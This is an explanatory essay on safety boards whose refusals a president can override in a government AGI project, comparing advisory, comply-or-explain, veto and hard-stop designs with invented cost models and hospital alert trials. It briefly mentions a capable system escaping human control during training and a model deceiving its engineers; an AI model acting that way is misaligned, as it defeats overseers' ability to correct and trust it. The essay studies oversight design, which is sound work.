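# Safety vetoes that a president can override: their value as friction and accountability

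## What an overridable safety veto is

An overridable safety veto is a refusal that stops an action unless a named higher authority decides to proceed anyway. A government building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, could give this veto to a safety body inside the project and let the president override it.

Suppose engineers on a government AGI project want to begin a training run, the months of computation during which a model learns from data, with ten times the computing power of the previous one. After reading the test results, the project's safety board refuses to approve the run because the current model behaved well in tests but less well in ordinary use, and nobody can explain the difference. Four days later, after advisers warn that a rival country is about to start a run of the same size, the president signs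 a one-page order to proceed, and the run starts that evening.

In this scene, the gate is the point that the engineers could not pass without a safety review. The president's order is an override, a decision to proceed against a safety body's refusal or advice. A waiver is an override granted in advance or as an exception to a standing rule. If the president had signed an exemption months earlier, for this run or for every run below a certain size, that would have been a waiver.

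### From advice to a hard stop

Safety bodies differ in how much effect their refusals have. The table compares four arrangements, from weakest to strongest, using the same board and training run in each.

| Arrangement | Effect of the board's refusal | What it takes to start the run anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Pure advice | None in law | The project's director decides, and owes nobody a reason |
| Comply-or-explain | The director has to answer it | The director gives reasons, usually in writing |
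| Overridable veto | The run stops | The president orders it to proceed |
| Hard stop | The run stops | The board changes its mind, or Congress changes the law |

A comply-or-explain rule lets a decision-maker depart from a standard or recommendation if they give reasons. For example, the energy secretary may reject the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's recommendations on American nuclear weapons sites with an explanation. An overridable veto also lets work go on once an official signs something, but the work stays stopped while the president is busy, undecided or out of reach, whereas under comply-or-explain it usually continues even if the explanation is late or thin. The veto also moves the decision upward, because the director can no longer set the refusal aside and has to take it to the White House.

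A hard stop is a refusal that nobody in the project or the executive branch may lawfully set aside. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes a board with roughly this power, under binding authority from Congress. A president who can dismiss the board's members at will and appoint more agreeable ones can in effect override it lawfully, and a president willing to break the law could ignore it.

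Congress could combine a veto with comply-or-explain by requiring a president who overrides it to explain the decision in writing. It could also let the president override the veto on some matters, such as the date of a training run, and make it a hard stop on others, such as connecting a model to weapons.

### Who decides, whether work waits, and who finds out

The word "veto" suggests that the objector's decision is final, that work stops, and that people learn of the objection. A designer can include any one of these features without the others.

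An overridable veto gives the president the final decision, but it does not necessarily stop work while that decision is pending. Suppose the rules let engineers start a training run while the board is still reviewing it. If the board refuses on the thirtieth day and the president takes another three weeks to rule on the refusal, the model may already have learned most of what it was going to learn. Preventing this requires an automatic pause, a rule that work stops while an objection is under consideration. A purely advisory panel with a thirty-day automatic pause would delay a run longer than a veto that the president can override within an hour.

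When the pause happens also matters. For most products, a pause before release would be enough. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that AI is different because catastrophic harm could occur during training or while only the developers are using the model. For example, an outsider could steal the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), or a sufficiently capable system could escape human control. If this argument is right, a pause only at release would come too late to prevent some of these harms.

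Designs can also differ in who learns of an override. It might be known only to the president and the head of the board, or disclosed to a few members of Congress with security clearances, or to everyone, either immediately or after ten years. A national AGI project would probably keep much of its work secret, so its designers would have to provide for publicity deliberately. A hard stop could be just as secret as an override. An advisory body with no power over the work, but with the right to publish its objections, could cause a president more trouble than a secret veto.

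### The idea of a national AGI project

A national AGI project would be a government-directed programme to build AI of the kind just described. The state might not have to take over the companies. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive control the distribution of essential materials and compel firms to accept national defence contracts. The government might in effect end large training runs elsewhere by claiming the necessary computing power for itself, while leaving the companies in private hands. Whether it could do so without Congress or the courts is disputed.

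The idea circulated in Silicon Valley for years before it reached Washington. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought it to a wide audience in June 2024 with his essay *Situational Awareness*. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) recounts his prediction that once security agencies grasped what was coming, the president would receive proposals as drastic as nationalising the research.

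The most official call came five months later from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security side of trade with China. The first of ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, a reference to the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. All 12 members voted to approve the report. Its definition of AGI is demanding and not quite consistent, since it describes systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain but would also beat the sharpest human minds at every task.

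The two specific measures under the recommendation are meant to speed up the project, and neither concerns safety review. The first would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The second would give the programme a "DX" rating, which puts its orders ahead of other customers' in the supply chain. When Axios (2025) asked about the danger of losing control of such a system, the commissioner Michael Kuiken replied that it would be better for the American government to have the capability than for the Chinese government to have it, and that the country would have to confront risks "along the way". The commissioners had left the project's details to the executive branch.

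After interviewing more than 100 specialists, Harris and Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, concluded that a national AGI project would need mechanisms like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group could use the technology unchecked. However, Gibbons (2026) points out in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the American president has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, and that members of Congress have introduced bills to limit that authority for first strikes. An AGI project that copied the nuclear arrangement exactly would therefore restrain everyone except the president.

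The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes the whole idea on free-market grounds. It argues that officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches deserve support, which would hurt competition and innovation.

### Whether one exists

As of early December 2026 there is no publicly known national AGI project, in the United States or elsewhere. The evidence is circumstantial, since governments do not announce that they have no such programme, and a secret one would leave few traces. But the public debate only makes sense if the leading developers are still private. In September Gibbons described the heads of the AI companies as the people who decide whether to release powerful models. At the end of October Ackerman was still calling for the government to take the companies over, in *We Need to Nationalize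 the AI Companies* (2026). The lack of action on the 2024 recommendation is unsurprising, since Congress often leaves the Commission's proposals alone, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

The nearest thing to a candidate is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026) reports that officials have likened its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, but building AGI is not its stated goal. The Energy Department leads the programme, and federal agencies have committed over $5 billion to it. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) describes 278 projects, most led by universities, that use AI to speed up scientific research on problems such as nuclear energy and new materials.

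Policymakers in Washington have talked more about owning shares in AI companies than about running laboratories. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) describes a Senate bill that would move half the equity of certain AI companies into a public fund, with voting rights and board seats. It also notes reports that the White House has discussed government stakes, though no details were public as of July. A large shareholder can influence a company's decisions, but this is less control than directing a programme to build AGI.

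The government can already affect private AI from outside. Two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, traces this to the US government and rules out technical or business causes. There is little agreement on a permanent role for government. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, judged in October that Congress and the president were far from consensus. Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology and are not aiming at AGI, although China's progress is the usual argument for an American project.

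### The claimed benefits and the objection

One of the four claims that defenders make for an overridable veto is that it leaves a record. To override the board, the president has to issue an order, which stays on file with the board's refusal. A later inquiry or president can then establish what the board warned of and when.

An override also identifies a decision-maker. In a large project, a dangerous step can result from dozens of small choices by engineers, managers and officials, none of whom quite decided to take it. After an override, there is a signed record of one person's decision to take that step.

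Delay depends on the automatic pause more than the veto's other benefits do. Even the four days in the opening scene would give engineers time to repeat a test, or another adviser time to reach the president. A longer pause might lead to new evidence or a compromise, such as a smaller run.

The last claim is that a president who overrides the veto loses support, time or freedom of action. Board members may resign, legislators may hold hearings, and opponents will quote the refusal if anything goes wrong. A president who expects this may prefer to meet the board's conditions, in which case the veto has worked without being overridden. Most of these losses occur only if people who weren't involved in the decision can find out about the override.

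Critics reply that people adapt to a gate they expect to get through. If the president always signs, the engineers will draft the override along with the application, and the board will either soften its refusals or see them become a formality. The override rate, the share of refusals or warnings that leaders override, rises as each override makes the next more ordinary. This decline in a gate's effect as overrides accumulate is called erosion. In the critics' view, an eroded gate can be worse than none, because outsiders see a safety review and assume it still works.

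### Why the evidence is indirect

No president has overruled a safety board in a national AGI project, so there is no direct evidence of what happens when one does. The available evidence is about parts of this arrangement or about similar arrangements.

Theorists have worked out how vetoes and advice should affect decisions, given assumptions about what each side wants and knows. Even sound reasoning can lead to wrong predictions if a real president and board don't fit those assumptions. Experiments in which people are free to dismiss warnings allow clean comparisons, but participants risk little and may face dozens of warnings in a sitting, while a president would face a handful in a term, with a staff to argue over each. Survey experiments, in which researchers show randomly chosen groups different versions of a story about a leader and compare the reactions, provide evidence about the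 political damage an override might do. But what people say about an imaginary decision may be a poor guide to how they would vote months after a real one.

The records of existing institutions describe real decisions, but the officials in them are mostly ministers, agency heads or company directors, and the hazards are often ones that engineers have understood for decades. AI companies are closest in subject matter, but their safety reviews are only a few years old, and the person who can overrule them is usually an executive with a product to sell.

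Institutional records have another weakness, which better counting would not fix. A low override rate can mean that leaders respect the board, or that its members have learned to refuse only what the leaders were ready to drop anyway. The records also omit training runs that engineers never proposed because they expected the board to say no. If the veto's defenders are right, discouraging such proposals is a good part of its effect.

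## What theory predicts about a veto that can be overridden

A simple model treats the president as someone who compares gains with costs. After the board refuses a project, such as a training run, the president estimates what there is to gain by going ahead. Against this stand the political cost of overriding and the cost of any delay that the rules impose. The president overrides the refusal if

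perceived gain > political cost + delay cost.

The figures in this model are invented. Suppose refused projects vary evenly in their value to the president, from 0 to 100. An override reduces a project's value by 30 through political damage and by 10 through delay. The president therefore overrides when a project is worth more than 40, which is true of 60% of refused projects, and drops the other 40%.

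Delay discourages an override only if it is still to come when the president decides. If the board spends 90 days on a review and refuses the run on the last day, those days are lost whether or not the president overrides the refusal. A president who can restart work immediately weighs the gain against only the political damage, and the share of refused projects that go ahead rises to 70%. A compulsory wait after the president signs the order would keep delay as a factor in the decision.

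The result also depends heavily on how much the president stands to gain. If a race with a rival country doubled the value of every project to the president, gains would range from 0 to 200, and the president would override 80% of refusals if the penalty for overriding stayed the same. If the board refused only projects worth at least 50, the president would override every refusal. An AGI project could come close to this case. By the time a large training run reaches the board, the government has paid for the computing power and senior officials have staked their reputations on the result.

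### How the political cost might fall or rise

Critics expect each override to make the next one easier. Suppose the political penalty for overriding the board halves each time the president does it, while the penalty from delay stays at 10.

| Overrides so far | Political cost | Total cost | Refused projects that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 40 | 60% |
| 1 | 15 | 25 | 75% |
| 2 | 7.5 | 17.5 | 82.5% |
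| 3 | 3.75 | 13.75 | 86.25% |
| Many | Close to 0 | Close to 10 | Close to 90% |

In the end only the delay still restrains the president. If officials also learn to shorten the delay, the share moves towards 100%.

How quickly the board loses its political force depends on how often it refuses projects. On these figures, the president overrides the board for the third time after about four refusals on average. A board that refuses one project a year would keep some of its force for most of a presidential term, while one that refuses a project every month would lose nearly all of it within half a year.

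In *Chaos and Rules*, a law review article about emergency powers, Gross (2003) explains why exceptional measures become ordinary. In the first crisis, people compare the government's measures with normal life. In the next, they compare them with the previous crisis, so measures that once looked extreme now look moderate. This is a change in what the public and officials will accept, unlike alert fatigue, in which a person stops paying attention to frequent warnings.

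Gross's clearest examples come from Israel. From the 1950s to the early 1970s, governments there issued emergency regulations sparingly and mainly for security. After the 1973 war, they began issuing them almost routinely in labour disputes and monetary matters, often when nothing was urgent. One scholar whom Gross cites described a "narcotic effect" on officials, who could now skip negotiating with workers. Menachem Begin, as opposition leader in 1951, denounced a set of emergency regulations inherited from British rule as tyrannical. His government later reformed part of them, but argued that a country under siege could not give up special measures altogether.

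These examples support the direction of change that the erosion model predicts, but not the rate. They also concern powers that were useful to a government week after week. By contrast, a president may have few occasions to override a safety board, and each override could be a public event.

Each override could also do the president more political damage than the last. The first may pass as a disagreement between experts, but by the third, overriding looks like a habit, and a congressional committee may be keeping count. If the damage rose by 10 each time, the share of refused projects going ahead would fall from 60% to 50% and then to 40%, reaching zero after six overrides.

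How politically difficult it is to override the board depends largely on what happened after earlier overrides. If one led to a visible accident, the board's next refusal would be very hard to set aside. But an early accident is unlikely, even if the board is right. Suppose each refused run carries a 10% chance of serious harm, which would be an alarming level of risk. The president could override three refusals and still have a 73% chance that nothing goes wrong. Most observers would then think the board overcautious, and overriding it would become politically easier, even though every warning had been accurate.

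### Conviction and danger

The model so far does not include how dangerous a project is. The president drops the projects they care least about, which need not be the riskiest. Suppose that 50 of 100 refused projects are dangerous and 50 are false alarms, and that the president's gain from a project is unrelated to its danger. If the president drops 40 of them, the veto stops 20 dangerous projects and 20 harmless ones. A lottery that cancelled 40% of refused projects would do as much for safety. The veto's only advantage over the lottery is that it spares the projects the president values most.

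The veto does worse than the lottery if more dangerous projects tend to be more valuable, which is plausible for AI, since a more capable system can do more good and more harm. Suppose the 50 dangerous projects are worth between 50 and 100 to the president, and the 50 harmless ones between 0 and 50. The president now overrides every refusal of a dangerous project and drops 40 of the harmless ones. The override rate is still 60%, so someone who looked only at that rate would think the veto was working as before.

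A crisis may also distort the president's estimates. Gross draws on psychological research to explain why governments overreact to terrorism. People think an event is more likely when they can easily picture it, pay little attention to probabilities when an outcome frightens them, and undervalue future costs. In an AGI project, these biases could push a president toward overriding a safety veto or toward upholding it. A rival's data centre in a satellite photograph is easier to picture than a loss of control over software, but a recording of a model deceiving its engineers might frighten a president more than any such photograph.

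The veto works better if the board's warning changes the president's mind. Suppose again that value and danger are unrelated, and that a well-argued report lowers the perceived gain by 30, but only when the danger is real. The president then drops any dangerous project that first seemed worth 70 or less, so the veto stops 35 of the 50 dangerous projects and only 20 of the harmless ones. Even in the unfavourable case, where all the dangerous projects are worth at least 50, the report stops 20 of them. Raising the political cost by 30 would stop just as many dangerous projects but more harmless ones.

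A refusal can have this effect only if the board sometimes approves projects. Suppose half of all proposed projects are dangerous, and the board refuses 90% of those and 30% of the harmless ones. A president who knows this can infer that a refused project has a 75% chance of being dangerous. If the board refuses everything, the chance is still 50%, as it was before the review.

Friction may help persuasion a little. A president who loses nothing by overriding has little reason to read the report. If overriding means a loss of 40 and the president values the project at 45, a modest cut to that estimate could change the decision, so the president has good reason to read the report. If the president values the project at 95, only a devastating report would change the decision.

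### What a written reason commits a president to

A duty to explain an override could restrain later overrides as well as the present one. The best-known account of how this works is the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's 1995 article *Giving Reasons*. According to a summary on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, someone who gives a reason makes a prima facie commitment to act within its scope, meaning a commitment that holds unless something else outweighs it.

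The commitment arises because a reason is more general than the decision it supports. An order that says only "proceed" applies to one training run, but if the president adds "because a rival country is about to start a run of the same size", that reason applies to every run in the same position. The president can still refuse to proceed the next time a rival is close, or proceed when none is, but people will then ask what has changed.

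The explanation makes a safety board's refusals harder to override when no rival is close, because the president has to find a new reason and explain why the old one no longer seems necessary. It makes them easier to override when a rival is close, because the president can point to the earlier decision. Suppose half of refused projects fall under the stated reason, and the political penalty for overriding is 15 for those and 45 for the rest. The president overrides 75% of refusals in the first group and 45% in the second. The overall rate is 60%, the same as before anyone gave reasons, but the mix of overridden projects is different.

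Whether the new mix is safer depends on the reason the president gives. A rival's progress, for example, has no bearing on whether a model is dangerous. If the president had written "proceed, because a repeated test shows that the discrepancy came from faulty equipment", later overrides would be easy to justify only where a similar test had removed the worry. A very broad reason, such as national security, covers almost any project and so commits the president to very little.

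Reasons also constrain officials less when they are insincere. *On the Importance of Being Earnest* (Krotoszynski, 2022) compares two bodies of American constitutional law. The first is the doctrine against prior restraint, which stops the government from blocking publication in advance. Federal judges apply it faithfully, and the paper treats it as an example of candid reasoning that limits judges. The second is the Supreme Court's set of rules for when to follow constitutional precedents, which the justices break far more often than they keep. A president is likely to be less bound by consistency than a judge, because no higher court sends back an override that conflicts with the last one.

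Stiglitz observes in *Bureaucratic Reasoning* that legal "realists" have long doubted that public reasons achieve much, and that researchers have rarely tested the question even though much of administrative law rests on the answer. According to the Notice & Comment post, Stiglitz's book on the subject leaves open whether a stated reason constrains later decisions. Stated reasons can only do so if an audience can compare one explanation with the next, and *Secret Reason-Giving* shows that the executive sometimes keeps its reasons secret.

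### A hard stop that may not hold

If a project is too dangerous to continue, a hard stop seems obviously better than a veto that the president can override. But a government may not respect a hard stop either. The president might evade it by moving the work to another agency or redefining the training run as a test, and Congress might abolish it. Let q be the probability that one of these things happens after a refusal. The hard stop then holds with probability 1 − q, compared with 40% for the overridable veto. It stops more projects if

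1 − q > 0.4, or q < 0.6.

The break-even value of q always equals the override rate. If erosion has raised that rate to 82.5%, a hard stop that fails 80% of the time still stops more projects than the veto. This comparison counts all stopped projects, whether or not they were worth stopping. With q at 20%, a hard stop would block 40 of the 50 dangerous projects in the earlier example, and also 40 of the 50 harmless ones.

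Unlike evasion, abolition ends the board's power over all later projects. Suppose that each refusal under a hard stop has a fixed chance of provoking Congress to abolish the hard stop without replacing it. The table gives the average number of projects that each arrangement would stop.

| Arrangement | Stopped out of 5 refusals | Stopped out of 10 refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Overridable veto, constant cost | 2.0 | 4.0 |
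| Overridable veto, political cost halves after each override | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Hard stop, 20% chance of abolition at each refusal | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Hard stop, 40% chance of abolition at each refusal | 1.4 | 1.5 |

After a hard stop is abolished, a "refusal" means a project that the board would have refused. The hard stop with a 20% risk of abolition does better than the constant veto over five refusals and slightly worse over ten. It does better than a veto that erodes over both five and ten. The choice therefore depends on how quickly overrides become easier and how likely a refusal is to lead to abolition, neither of which anyone has measured for an AGI project.

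Gross offers the fullest argument for expecting hard stops to fail. Under the view Gross calls "Business as Usual", the law is the same in an emergency as in peacetime. Gross considers this view naive or hypocritical, because governments that believe the nation's survival is at stake take whatever measures they think necessary. Israel's security service, for example, used force in interrogations when its officers found the legal limits too tight. In 1987 an official commission concluded that a legal system that knew of this conduct but did not acknowledge it could be accused of hypocrisy. Gross argues that once the public sees that practice departs from the law, it may lose respect for other laws too.

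On this argument, a president should be able to override the veto openly because the alternative is evading it. A president who is sure that a rival is about to gain a decisive lead will start the training run anyway, and a signed order is better than a secret programme with no safety board.

Gross also sets out a reply, drawing on Schauer, that it can make sense to forbid something even though people will sometimes do it. Schauer accepts that courts will give way to a government under extreme pressure, but does not think anyone should tell them they may, since they might then give way under milder pressure. The same may be true of presidents. Suppose a president would lose 80 by evading a hard stop, which means breaking the law and risking a court fight, but only 40 by using an override. The president would evade the hard stop for the 20% of refused projects worth more than 80, but would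 use the override for those and another 40%. The difference is greatest where the dangerous projects are the valuable ones. If dangerous projects are worth 50 to 100, the hard stop would still block 60% of them, while the veto with an override would block none.

Gross's own proposal is that officials facing a catastrophe may break the law, provided that they admit it openly, and the public then decides whether to approve. The public could approve through an act of Congress that protects the officials from prosecution, or by re-electing them after a campaign in which the matter was a major issue. Without approval, they could lose their jobs, face impeachment or go on trial. The officials have to act before they know whether the public will approve, and Gross argues that this uncertainty adds to the burden of acting. In the model, a one-in-two chance of a penalty of 60 would raise that burden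 from 40 to 70, and the share of refused projects going ahead would fall from 60% to 30%.

A lawful override gives up this deterrent, since a president who follows the procedure needs no pardon. But Gross's proposal could also erode respect for the law. Gross concedes that officials who break the law and go unpunished may come to like doing it, and some critics would rather bend the law than let a government get used to ignoring it. The proposal also relies on officials to confess, and an official who broke the law in a classified AI project could decide that confessing would itself endanger national security.

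### What overruling does to reviewers

The model has taken the quality of the board's warnings as given. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain why that quality might depend on how often the president overrules the board. In their model, formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. A superior can have formal authority without real authority. For example, a minister who has to approve hundreds of proposals and has no time to study them will sign most of them, so the officials who wrote the proposals have real authority.

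The superior and a subordinate each spend effort to find out which of several projects is best, and they do not want quite the same thing. Let E be the probability that the superior succeeds, and e the probability that the subordinate does. The subordinate gets a benefit b from their own favourite project, and on average a fraction β of that benefit if the superior's favourite goes ahead. With g(e) standing for the cost of the subordinate's effort, the subordinate can expect

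E × β × b + (1 − E) × e × b − g(e).

The first term covers the cases in which the superior knows enough to choose. The superior then picks their own favourite whatever the subordinate has learned, so the subordinate's effort does not appear in this term. Effort benefits the subordinate only in the second term, when the superior is uninformed and accepts the subordinate's recommendation. The subordinate therefore works until the cost of a little more effort equals (1 − E) × b. As E rises, this amount shrinks, and so does the effort.

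As an invented example, let b be 100 and the cost of effort be 50 × e². The subordinate's best choice is then e = 1 − E. The subordinate finds the answer 80% of the time if the superior is informed 20% of the time, but only 40% of the time if the superior is informed 60% of the time.

A safety reviewer may respond in much the same way. Finding an unknown hazard in a model can take weeks of work that nobody has asked for, and a reviewer who expects the president to proceed regardless may run only the standard tests. The board's reports then become less thorough, the president has less reason to heed them, and the override rate rises further. This is a second way the veto can weaken, and it can happen even if the public stays interested.

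The president's case is in one respect worse than the one Aghion and Tirole analyse. In their model, the superior overrules the subordinate only when informed, so the organisation loses some of the subordinate's effort but gains the superior's knowledge. A president who overrides a veto out of conviction may discourage the reviewers without knowing anything they do not.

But reviewers also differ from the subordinates in the model. Someone who believes that a training run could cause a catastrophe may work harder after losing an argument, and a reviewer who expects investigators to read the file later has a reason to be thorough even if the president ignores the review. Aghion and Tirole also point out that other economic models predict that supervision has the opposite effect. When everyone knows in advance what misconduct looks like, as with embezzlement or tax evasion, closer checking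 makes people behave better. Closer checking by the president would likewise improve the parts of a safety reviewer's job that are of this kind, such as confirming that the engineers ran every required test. The discouraging effect applies to the search for problems that nobody has listed.

Aghion and Tirole discuss "contingent delegation", an arrangement that closely resembles an overridable veto. The subordinate decides, and the superior can reverse the decision, but only at a high cost. The superior therefore steps in when a great deal is at stake and otherwise lets the decision stand, even when another choice would have been somewhat better. The subordinate has more incentive to gather information than if every decision needed prior approval, but less than with full independence. Defenders of friction can therefore argue that a high political cost not only stops some projects but also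 gives reviewers reason to expect that their work will usually count, a benefit the simple cost model misses.

A superior can give a similar assurance by building a reputation for overruling only on important matters. This works if the superior is patient and will deal with many subordinates over time. A president early in a first term might meet these conditions, but one with six months left in office has less reason to maintain such a reputation among safety reviewers.

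Overruling can also affect what information reviewers pass on. In the model, a subordinate whose aims differ sharply from the superior's may hold back information that would help the superior investigate, because a better-informed superior overrules more often. A board that distrusted the president might likewise report its conclusion but leave out details that the president's staff could use to argue against it. The president would then have less information that could change their mind, and the veto is sensitive to danger only because the president's mind can change. When the two sides trust each other, the subordinate may instead share more because the superior has the last word.

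Self-censorship can distort the override rate, a problem that Aghion and Tirole also raise. In a hypothetical case, the board considers 100 projects unsafe and the president would insist on 60 of them. If the engineers propose all 100 and the board refuses them all, the override rate is 60%. If the engineers foresee which 40 the president would not insist on and never propose them, the rate is 100%. If instead the board foresees which 60 the president would insist on and approves them, the rate is zero. The same 60 projects go ahead in every case, but in the last one there is no record that the board objected to them.

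### Who takes the blame

An override identifies the president as the person responsible, but it may also make everyone else feel less responsible. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) reports laboratory experiments in which participants could divide money fairly, divide it unfairly, or delegate the choice to someone else. Other participants could then punish them. Delegating did shift responsibility for the outcome, and the prospect of shifting it was a strong motive for delegating.

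Engineers and managers on an AGI project could use the president in this way. A director who doubts that a training run is safe might propose it anyway, expecting the board to catch any problem and the president to make the final decision. After an override, an engineer who notices something worrying may assume that the president has already accepted the risk, even if the president has never heard of that problem.

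The board's position is less clear, because a refusal is a decision and does not hand the choice to anyone else. Still, the override could make refusing too easy. If a refused project goes ahead and fails, the board has a written record of its objection, a protection its members lack when a project they approved fails. An unnecessary refusal mainly burdens the president, who has to override it or do without the project. A board that responded to these incentives would refuse nearly everything, and the president would learn as little from its refusals as from those of the board that never says yes.

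A hard stop would partly correct this, since board members would have to answer for the projects they blocked as well as those they approved. It would also let the president blame the board for falling behind a rival. That excuse is weaker under an overridable veto, because anyone who knows the rules knows the president could have gone ahead. The president can regain some protection from blame if the rules allow a deputy to sign the override, which is the same escape that participants in the experiments took.

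## Experiments on people who can override a warning

Hospital experiments have tested how much an obstacle deters doctors who can get past it, and whether warnings lose their force with repetition. Theorists can only make assumptions about these effects on presidents. Doctors in many hospitals order drugs through software that checks each order against the patient's record. If the software finds a problem, such as an allergy or a second drug that reacts badly with the first, it shows an alert, which the doctor can usually override. Researchers can show one kind of alert to a random half of the doctors and another kind to the rest, so a difference in what the two groups prescribe is probably due to the alert.

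### Soft stops and hard stops

A soft stop is an alert that a doctor can override on their own, though usage varies a little. Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes (2018), in *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, use the term for alerts that a doctor usually only has to acknowledge. *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders* calls those passive alerts and reserves "soft stop" for cases where the software requires a reason.

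A hard stop blocks the order, but the term is looser in medicine than it is for safety boards. Feldman and colleagues count an alert as a hard stop even if the doctor can continue after consulting a pharmacist or specialist. A safety board that could be bypassed this way would have only an overridable veto. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, uses the more accurate term "nearly hard stop" for an alert that blocks an order unless the doctor certifies, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needs it.

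A soft stop that requires a reason is therefore close to comply-or-explain, and a nearly hard stop is close to an overridable veto. The comparison is imperfect because the doctor who receives the warning is usually the one who overrides it. In an AGI project, the board would stop the engineers, and a president who may never have looked at the proposal before would decide whether to override the board.

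### Writing a reason into the patient's record

Viruses cause colds, flu and most cases of bronchitis, and antibiotics don't work against viruses. Doctors generally know this but often prescribe antibiotics anyway. In *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, Persell, Friedberg and colleagues (2013) therefore designed a measure that asked doctors to justify these prescriptions, rather than one that taught them anything new. When a doctor ordered an antibiotic for one of these illnesses, a window showed a summary of the guideline and asked the doctor to either explain the order in their own words or cancel it. The explanation went into the patient's record, where colleagues could read it. If the doctor kept the order but gave no explanation, the software inserted "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given".

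Persell and colleagues expected this "accountable justification" to work partly by reminding doctors of their profession's recommendations and partly by exposing departures from the guideline to colleagues' judgement. It also made prescribing an antibiotic more work than leaving it out, since only prescribing one required typing. A written override order would also expose a president to judgement and take some effort. But it would remind the president of a professional standard only if the president accepted the board as an authority on the matter.

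The pilot found no sign that the justification prompt worked. Persell, Doctor and colleagues (*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, 2016) tried it for a year on 27 doctors and one nurse practitioner at a single Chicago clinic. They also tested a list of alternative treatments and a monthly email that compared each clinician with the colleagues who prescribed least. They assigned the three measures at random in every possible combination, including none, so 14 clinicians received the prompt and 14 did not.

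Antibiotic prescribing for illnesses that did not call for it fell from 22.2% of visits to 4.7% among clinicians with the prompt, and from 29.4% to 5.9% among those without it. After adjustment for the other measures and for each clinician's earlier habits, the odds of a prescription were 2% lower with the prompt (odds ratio 0.98, 95% confidence interval 0.42 to 2.29). The interval is wide enough that the prompt could have more than halved the odds or more than doubled them.

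Even the four clinicians who received none of the measures cut their rate from 12.3% to 3.4%. Persell and colleagues suspected a Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behaviour because they know they are being studied. The clinicians also worked together and could have influenced one another, and by the end there was little unjustified prescribing left to prevent. If the Hawthorne explanation is right, knowing that their prescriptions were being counted changed the clinicians' behaviour more than having to explain them did. A president might respond similarly to a published tally of overrides, with or without reasons.

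The larger trial, which Meeker and colleagues published in JAMA in 2016, avoided some of these problems. It followed 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles for 18 months. The researchers assigned whole practices, each in its own building, so that clinicians with the prompt were less likely to influence those without it. Prescribing fell by 11.0 percentage points in the control practices, which received only education about the guidelines. The accountable justification produced a further fall of 7.0 points.

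In 2017 Linder and colleagues reported results for the year after the researchers ended all the interventions. The table combines the two sets of results, and the follow-up figures are taken from CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*.

| Measure | Fall beyond that in control practices, in percentage points (95% interval) | Prescribing rate when the measures ended | Rate a year later |
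|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | – | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 5.0 (−0.1 to 7.8) | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Accountable justification | 7.0 (2.9 to 9.1) | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 5.2 (1.6 to 6.9) | 4.8% | 6.3% |

The gap between the justification practices and the control practices shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Only the practices that had received the comparison emails still did significantly better than the control practices. Linder and colleagues suggested that clinicians quickly noticed when the prompts disappeared, whereas the emails might have led them to see themselves as careful prescribers.

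These results support one version of the friction argument. The prompt still made a difference after a year and a half, which would be unlikely if people soon learned to type anything and move on. But it seems to have worked by adding effort each time rather than by teaching a lasting lesson. A president's duty to explain may be similar. If so, it would restrain overrides only while it remained in force, and waiving it for a class of training runs would remove most of the benefit too.

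The evidence is also thin. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* (Wang and Groene, 2020) reviewed 17 studies and listed only these two trials under accountable justification, and the same researchers worked on both. In that review, changing the default option and comparing physicians with their peers had the most consistent record, but a president has no current peers to be compared with.

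### A nearly hard stop on a dangerous combination

Warfarin prevents blood clots, and patients who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Brian Strom, who led a trial of a nearly hard-stop alert for this combination, considered the interaction one of very few known to matter in practice. The alert was therefore a good one by the standards of prescribing software, and the trial was a fair test of what happens when a warning about a real danger is hard to override.

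The trial began in August 2006 at two Philadelphia hospitals, where researchers randomly divided 1,981 clinicians into two groups. In the intervention group, clinicians who tried to order both drugs saw an on-screen message that the order could not go through. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, they could override it by entering in the order that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, or by telephoning the pharmacist. In the control group, a pharmacist telephoned the clinician to point out the problem, as was the hospitals' usual practice.

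The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts in the intervention group (57.2%) and 20 of 148 in the control group (13.5%). At the control group's rate, the clinicians facing the block would have dropped only about 26 orders. Few changes to prescribing software have had an effect this large.

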